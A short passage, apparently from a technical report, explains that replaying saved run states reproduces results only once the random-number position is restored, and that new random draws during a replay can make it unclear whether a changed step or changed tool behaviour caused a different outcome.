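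The saved states had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers restored that too, every run matched the original. The final grades had matched even before that, and the test involved no language model, so it doesn't show that published attributions are wrong. But if a replay changes the step under study and also draws new random numbers, it can change whether a tool fails. If the result is different, a developer can't tell from that one replay whether the change to the step or the change in the tool's behavior caused it.
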